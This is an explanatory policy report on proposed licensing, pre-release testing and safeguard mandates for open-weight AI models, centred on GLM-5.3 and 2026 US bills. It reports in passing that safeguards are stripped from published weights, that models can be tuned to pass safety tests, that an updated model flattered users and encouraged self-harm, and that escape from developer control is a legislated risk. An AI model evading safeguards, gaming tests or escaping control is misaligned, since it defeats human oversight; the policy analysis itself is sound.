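# Proposed licensing, pre-release review and safeguard mandates for open-weight AI models

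## What changes when model weights are published?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that are enough to run it, for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can use it without the developer's knowledge, change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Since 2023, legislators, safety groups and officials have therefore proposed rules that would apply before publication. Some would require the developer to obtain government approval. Others would require tests of the model's dangers, safeguards that resist removal, or registration. By December 2026 no country had enacted a licensing requirement for open weights, although European law already places some duties on the companies that publish them.

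### Weights and the ways to share them

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) launched in August 2026, has 753.3 billion weights, according to noze's technical note *GLM-5.3*. At one byte per weight, they take up roughly 750 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model that large takes expensive server hardware, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

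A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. According to Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, this has been the usual American arrangement, in which the laboratory keeps the weights private and sells access through an application programming interface (API) that carries customers' requests to the model and returns its answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places several intermediate forms of access on a spectrum between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can copy.

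Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people call them that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* likewise objects that without data and code, outsiders inherit the developer's design decisions and cannot properly study them. The distinction matters little for the licensing, review and safeguard proposals, because the weights alone are enough to use or alter a model.

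Laws most often define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights in use at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Z.ai's earlier *GLM-5* uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Bills usually define "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, by an amount of training compute.

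Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A derivative model is one made by altering another model's published weights.

### GLM-5.3 from training to alteration

TechNode (2026) reported that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited the gains to post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a base model for particular work. That stage included practice at finding software vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's skill at attack rose while its base stayed the same, which matters to anyone drafting a compute threshold.

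On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further safety work, and it gave selected security partners access first. During that time the model was in practice closed, and Z.ai could protect it as such. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen list the layers of protection: a screen for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

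Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in late August, three days ahead of schedule. The company wrote its own licence, which is close to the permissive MIT licence common in software, and nobody had to apply for access. noze counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September. A later Hugging Face record lists 442,064.

Once a model's weights are published, other people can alter and repost it. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described copies of GLM-5.3 whose makers had removed the model's refusals. Hugging Face had taken down one that its maker advertised for offensive cyber work, but another by the same maker stayed up. A Hugging Face user has also reposted the whole of GLM-5 under the name X-5, so the model would still be available if Z.ai deleted its own upload.

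People also routinely modify open-weight models for harmless purposes. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family had more than 300,000 derivatives, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users increasingly make derivatives rather than only downloading models.

### Which protections end at download

A developer that hosts a model can pass every request and answer through a separate program that blocks the dangerous ones. This filter is not part of the weights, so even if the developer publishes it alongside them, a user can switch it off with no effort (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

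Publishing the weights also ends the developer's control over customers. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. A host can also monitor for abuse and cut off abusers. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 and reports that it disrupted every case. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer can't see the requests and has no account to close.

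The most consequential change is that the developer loses the power to repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would choose whether to install it.

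*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer and the sites that distribute its model can stop further downloads from those sites, but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can keep sharing directly with each other. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them closed can still publish them later. If someone discovers a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability a year after release, it will work on every copy already in circulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the copies cross borders, which makes their misuse a shared international concern.

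Some protection remains after the weights are published. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learned it, though a user can still supply the material later. Refusal training remains in the published weights until somebody removes it, which is often cheap. Hosting sites can enforce their own rules on what they carry. The cost and skill required also keep many people from altering the largest models, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they add that one professional team can strip the safeguards and repost the model, which ordinary users can then use without the skill to alter it themselves.

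Closed models offer less protection than their design suggests. Users bypass filters, and some hosts sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to override a model's refusals. A fair comparison sets open-weight models against hosted models as companies actually run them.

### Why publish, and why hesitate

Much AI safety research requires the weights themselves. Researchers can do only part of their work on a model's internal workings through an API. Thinking Machines, an American company that has released two open-weight models, observes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the field learned how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could examine open weights directly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. Even with the weights, researchers cannot trace a model's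 bias to its source without the training data, which few developers publish.

The other benefits are practical. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and send no records to an outside firm. Vonk (2026) writes in *Open weights, no brakes* that a local model "can't be taken away from you, repriced, or quietly changed", as a supplier's model can be. People can adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect. New firms can compete without paying for training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, but they doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. Z.ai defended its own release on security grounds, arguing that small teams and open-source maintainers should have the defensive tools that a few closed developers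 now control.

Attackers get all of this too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques defeat its safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly strengthened malicious actors, but acknowledged that it also helps defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. The harm from open image models is not in dispute. People have fine-tuned them to make sexual pictures of real individuals without their consent, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

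Harm can also be unintentional. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and a flaw in a popular base model carries over to the products built on it, where no central host can fix it.

There is less evidence of serious harm from language models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that the model is safe, because Z.ai cannot observe how people use the copies and attackers have no reason to disclose which model they used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns in general against inferring safety from a lack of reported harm.

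### Marginal risk

Both cases leave open how much any single release changes. Kapoor and colleagues gave the debate its standard tool for judging this, marginal risk. It is the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their six-step method requires an analyst to identify the threat and likely attacker, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, present evidence that open models add risk, assess how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own provisional analysis found low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable risk in non-consensual sexual imagery. The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024 and has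 held up poorly, as they expected such findings might.

Vonk describes an Anthropic test in which a model had to take full control of a program's execution in 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of them and GLM-5.2 in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, some four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore raised the success rate of the best model attackers could download from 0 to 4 percent on this test. If another company had published an equally good model a month earlier, releasing GLM-5.3 would have added almost nothing, even though its weights and weak safeguards would have been the same.

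How much publishing a model's weights changes depends on the model used for comparison. GLM-5.3 appears to add nothing new compared with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 6 percent on the test. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, so attackers could not use it instead. It also matters whether the model is tested before or after tampering. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a capable adversary could get out of the weights after tampering, since an attacker will not run the version that refuses.

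Before deciding to publish the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions offered no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than models already available for download.

Marginal risk has three weaknesses as a basis for rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so each release in a series may pass the test while the total risk rises. The test is also strictest for the first developer to publish and lets later ones through. Finally, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or what would be lost by withholding it.

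### Instruments for acting before or after release

At present, developers largely make these judgements themselves, and they can change their policies at any time. Z.ai chose its own two-week delay. In December 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a framework that restricts the release of weights under certain conditions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

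Legislators can regulate the release of model weights with six main instruments, which they can combine. A duty to notify works much like a licence if the authority may object during a waiting period. A safeguard mandate formally permits release, but it is in practice a ban if no developer can meet the standard.

| Instrument | What it demands | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
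| Ban | No publication of weights above a set line | Before upload | Yes, every release it covers |
| Licence | Approval from an authority | Before upload | Yes, by refusal or delay |
| Pre-release assessment | Tests of the model's dangers | Between training and upload | Only if the law adds a pass mark or a power to refuse; otherwise it delays |
| Safeguard mandate | Protections in the weights that survive alteration | During training, with a check before upload | Yes, when the developer cannot meet the standard |
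| Notification | A report to an authority or an entry in a register | Shortly before or after upload | No, unless the authority may object |
| Liability | Payment for harm that the release causes | After the harm | Not directly; the expected cost may deter the developer |

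## Who has proposed that governments license or forbid the release of weights?

Most proposals made between 2023 and 2025 came from the United States, from researchers, two senators, a consultancy under contract to the State Department and several advocacy groups. Only a few specifically address the publication of weights. The others would require a licence for any sufficiently powerful model, and they cover open weights because publishing a model is one way of deploying it.

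### LLaMA and the first licensing proposals

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to explain the decision to release it (U.S. Senate, 2023). They granted that open models benefit research and competition, but argued that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

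The senators asked what risks Meta had assessed, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had any policy for withholding highly capable models. They proposed no rule, but experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* later reported that Meta was nonetheless preparing a version for business use. Meta had not published LLaMA's weights, so a ban on publishing weights would not by itself have prevented the leak.

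*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for a licence. Its 24 authors, who did not all endorse every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under the paper's scheme, a developer would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to train one, because a model can be stolen before its release. To get and keep the licence, the developer would have to assess the model's dangers, let outside experts test it and watch for new risks after deployment. A regulator could fine violators or revoke the licence, but the paper did not choose an agency for this role.

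Their proposal covered models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They suggested 10²⁶ training operations as a rough first test, which they expected to cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

Anderljung and colleagues called open release of model weights a potential public good but thought it prudent to hold back dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". In their illustrative scheme, a model with no severe risk faces no extra restriction. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer restricts transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitors the model for perhaps twelve months. If severe risks remain that the developer cannot mitigate, it does not deploy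 the model and considers deleting it. A developer cannot screen recipients on a public download page, so in practice only a finding of no severe risk would clear a model for open release.

U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that September. It is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body", but its first sentence says only that companies "should be required to register". The next makes licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting, which suggests that the body could refuse a licence. The requirements would apply to "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or high-risk uses such as facial recognition, with no compute threshold. The framework specifies no fines and relies on the new body and private lawsuits for enforcement.

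The framework does not mention open weights, but a developer in Meta's position would presumably still have needed a licence. The senators also wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia, which is difficult to reconcile with letting anyone download them. Georgetown University's CSET noted news reports that a bill would follow. The bill the two senators introduced in 2025 would require considerably less than the framework.

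### Proposals aimed at publication itself

In 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". Anderljung and colleagues quote his remarks.

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials, made the most far-reaching proposal. The State Department commissioned its action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), for $250,000 but did not endorse it. Under the plan, a Frontier AI Systems Administration would license development and deployment, backed by civil and criminal liability. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, companies would need permission to train and deploy models above one compute threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal.

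Accounts differ on what Gladstone wanted for open weights. The plan's executive summary warns that AI is prone to proliferate, "particularly in the case of open-access AI models", but does not call for a ban. TIME, which obtained the full document before publication, reported that it said authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. The headline of The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* omits "consider", and TIME itself later refers to a "recommendation to outlaw".

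The plan's compute tiers would have restricted publication even without a separate ban. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes an example in which regulation begins at 10²³ operations, tightens at 10²⁴ and forbids development at 10²⁵. Mowshowitz took the middle tier to rule out publishing weights, because Gladstone considered even a leak of such a model irreversible and a possible threat to national security. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would have fallen in the forbidden tier. Developers would also have had a legal duty to safeguard their weights.

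Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the plan, told TIME that he considered open source "overall massively positive for the world" and had looked for ways to avoid the recommendation. He was persuaded by how cheaply users can strip a published model's safeguards. The US government did not adopt the idea. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restricting weights, although it wanted the government to keep the option for future models.

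Others proposed narrower measures that would apply before publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* supported the ENFORCE Act, an export-control bill, on condition that Congress close "loopholes from open publication of model weights". A Hoover Institution (2024) report has a section on the need for independent risk evaluation before open-weight release. *Beyond the Binary* later proposed tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

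### Permits for every powerful model

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, turned the licensing idea into draft legislation. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combines permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, stricter civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the draft as the counterpart of Gladstone's proposal for a licensing agency. The draft is a general permit scheme that could cover the publication of weights, among other things.

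Neil Chilson, a critic, said the draft's emergency powers would last six months. Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), replied that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval (*Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). A post on the draft, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quoted press coverage saying that no member of Congress had sponsored it. CAIP issued a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025.

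In its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*, the London-based campaign group ControlAI proposed that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years, partly by licensing the training of powerful models. Open release was a secondary concern.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have the Department of Energy test such systems for risks including loss of control and use as weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the bill defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

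To deploy a model under the bill, a developer would have to "participate in the program" and supply what the department requests. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no safety criteria for a model to meet and gives the department no power to refuse deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) nevertheless reported that the bill would prohibit deployment until a model "meets the bill's required safety criteria". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) instead found no authority for regulatory oversight in the bill, but described it as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into an active one.

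The second reading is closer to the text, though the bill does not define participation. The department might argue that a developer who publishes before the tests end has not participated, which would let it delay releases. The bill also leaves unclear how a daily fine would work for weights that nobody can withdraw. It defers the question of licensing, requiring the department to recommend within 360 days a permanent system of oversight, including any "licensing requirements". The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. PYMNTS noted that the bill ran against the White House's preference for minimal regulation. The 2026 bills took up some of the same ideas.

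### The argument for approval before release

The proposals differ in reach, but most of them rest on some version of this argument:

1. Some future models may give their users the means to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers cannot reliably predict which models will do so, and users can remove the safeguards from published weights.
3. Nobody can recall the weights, so a fine, a lawsuit or a corrected version comes too late.
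4. Developers race one another and would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, so they will take too few precautions on their own.
5. An independent authority should therefore examine the most capable models before release and be able to stop the dangerous ones.

The third premise is the strongest. The first depends on evidence that changes with each generation of models. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities that dangerous. They also applied a version of the marginal-risk test. GLM-5.3's performance at cyberattacks makes the first premise more plausible for cyberattacks, but is little evidence about biological weapons.

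Gladstone's evidence for the fourth premise is thin. The company consulted more than 200 people, but Mowshowitz, who shares its worries, objected that it quoted three concerned laboratory insiders without reporting how many others agreed. The economic reasoning does not depend on those interviews, since a company that loses a race because it was careful suffers the loss immediately.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires an authority that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Safety tests may not be enough for this. According to The Decoder, Gladstone's plan advised regulators not to rely on them, because a developer who knows the questions can tune a model to pass. Mowshowitz thought the best objection to regulation was that governments do it badly, and that rules grow or change in ways their designers never wanted, but he still preferred regulation to none. S.2938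 partly avoids the problem by gathering test results before Congress decides on a licence. If regulators cannot trust the tests, a licensing law has to use something easier to measure, and most drafters have chosen training compute.

### Do compute thresholds go stale?

Anderljung and colleagues listed three advantages of a compute threshold: a developer can estimate its training compute before it begins, regulators need little judgement to apply the threshold, and a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can probably afford to comply. The main drawback they listed is that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year. If efficiency doubled annually, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

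GLM-5 used roughly one-fourteenth of the compute that would trigger S.2938. The bill's threshold would also miss GLM-5.3, unless the later training that gave that model its hacking skill used many times the original compute. Gladstone's example would have placed a model with GLM-5's compute in the tier where Mowshowitz thought publication was off limits. It would also have placed GPT-3.5 in that tier, though he did not think publishing that model's weights would be "that big a deal". A threshold low enough to cover a strong small model would also cover many models that pose little danger.

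Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. Alternatively, regulators could exempt every model expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues recognized that this exemption could miss a model made dangerous by a new algorithm or better data, even if it was expected to be weaker. They did not settle on either method.

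Gladstone preferred to let an agency set the numbers. Its team replied to Mowshowitz's post that the published thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat them as a proposal anyway. Under the example thresholds, a model that scored 70 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, would enter the stricter tier even if it had used less compute. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, CAIP also wanted the oversight body to adjust the thresholds as it learned more.

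S.2938 gives the executive much less freedom. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Requiring Congress's approval guards against an agency steadily widening its own remit, a risk Anderljung and colleagues call "regulatory creep". It also makes the threshold slow to change, and lowering it would do nothing about weights already in circulation.

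Open release also creates a gap because a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further until it exceeded the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models that used ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the hundredfold margin would extend some requirements down to 10²⁴, which would include GLM-5.

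A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a legal limit on compute also gives researchers a strong reason to do more with less, so the link between compute and danger could weaken faster. In its plan, Gladstone considered blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded, according to TIME, that this might harm the American industry and prove unfeasible. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their approach depends on powerful models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could make them, they wrote, it might be better to regulate how people use the models and to strengthen society's defences.

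## What would the US bills of 2026 require before a release?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several bills and drafts on frontier models, which differ widely in what they would require before a developer publishes a model's weights. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would have government staff test the model first and would let the Commerce Secretary block the release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let a developer publish a report and the weights at the same time. Congress has enacted none of them, and existing federal reviews rest on an executive order and companies' promises.

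### Federal reviews without a statute

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the announcement led to a marked change in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In early June the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September, is also a set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest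 AI bills yet*, 2026).

Reporting on the order and the accord does not establish whether either covers open releases. Reviewers can test an open-weight model before its release as easily as a closed one, but a developer can decline a voluntary review, or complete it and publish anyway. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, named six companies that had agreed to the December deadline: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Z.ai was not among them. OpenAI and Meta have both published weights, so their auditors may well look at open releases.

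The reviews may be less voluntary in practice than they are on paper. Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Ted Lieu has said that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Companies that expect similar restrictions have good reason to cooperate with the reviews.

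### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core frontier-oversight provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that appeared seven weeks earlier.

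The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in S.2938, the 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. A company of any size that has trained such a model is a "frontier developer". To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must meet thresholds for both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, counting affiliated companies. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each higher tier keeps the duties of the ones below.

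Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. The report would cover matters such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. Only large developers would have to have a framework, so a company in the lowest tier could publish a report with no risk assessment. A large developer would also have to follow its framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it does, and join a Commerce Department registry.

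A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is the bill's standard. The assessor could recommend changes and alert the government, but it could not stop a release. The assessor's licence is the only one in the July bill. A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.

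The bill covers published weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits posting weights for download. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count. The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment significant enough to require a new risk assessment. A company that had sold access to a model for a year and then published the weights would therefore have to file a second report. If the company were very large, the Commerce Department could also order a special assessment. The company would not have to wait for a response in either case before publishing the weights.

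FRONTIER adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. This partly closes a gap in earlier proposals, which was that a second developer could take a published model over the threshold. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the second company appears to owe the report.

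The same calculation works badly for small changes to a model already above the threshold. If a hobbyist fine-tunes such a model on a single machine, the total compute behind the result still exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The text does not specify whether the hobbyist, who contributed almost none of that compute, "has trained" a frontier model. If so, everyone who reposts an altered copy would have to publish a report or risk a fine. If not, a person could remove a model's refusals and repost it without having to publish a report.

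A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds every two years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the Under Secretary could only increase them. The bill tells the official to consider better algorithms, even though those are a reason to lower a compute threshold. GLM-5 falls far below the compute threshold, and no regulation under this bill could lower it to cover a later model trained with as little compute.

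### Trahan's revision, SAFE and MONITOR

Trahan later revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although the two were still talking in December. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with SAFE and MONITOR. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

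Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of SAFE on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

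SAFE would apply earlier in development than a release rule does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties but gives no amounts in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

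Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had already argued that the law should require AI companies to admit independent monitors. His bill goes further, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, as they would under the revised FRONTIER.

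The comparison gives no compute thresholds, fines or time limits for these three bills, and it does not discuss published weights. Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense, so a rule about releasing models would cover it unless the bill made an exception.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint that relied on private assessors, noted that a private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch. It suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. But it also warned that a pre-release check is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the government fell behind under a law like SAFE, models could be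 either delayed or approved without careful review.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

### What the government would have to show

The July FRONTIER text is the most detailed on when the government may intervene. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

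- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" here means the risk is present or impending. The Secretary would not have to show that an attack was about to happen, so the planned upload of a model that could help build a biological weapon might be enough.

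The definition also contains a form of the marginal-risk test, because it excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse an answer by showing that a rival's open-weight model gives the same one, although that comparison would count in the developer's favour under the method Kapoor and colleagues proposed. The clause on weapons does not specify that the other source must be something other than a foundation model. A developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is already "publicly available", and the text does not clearly rule this out.

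The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. If it asks on the tenth day, it is due a decision by the fortieth, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional order expires. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

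An order could also be narrow. The bill lets the Secretary restrict particular "channels of access" or tie the restriction to missing safeguards, so the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights but still let it sell access through an API. If renewed repeatedly, such an order would in effect ban open release of that one model.

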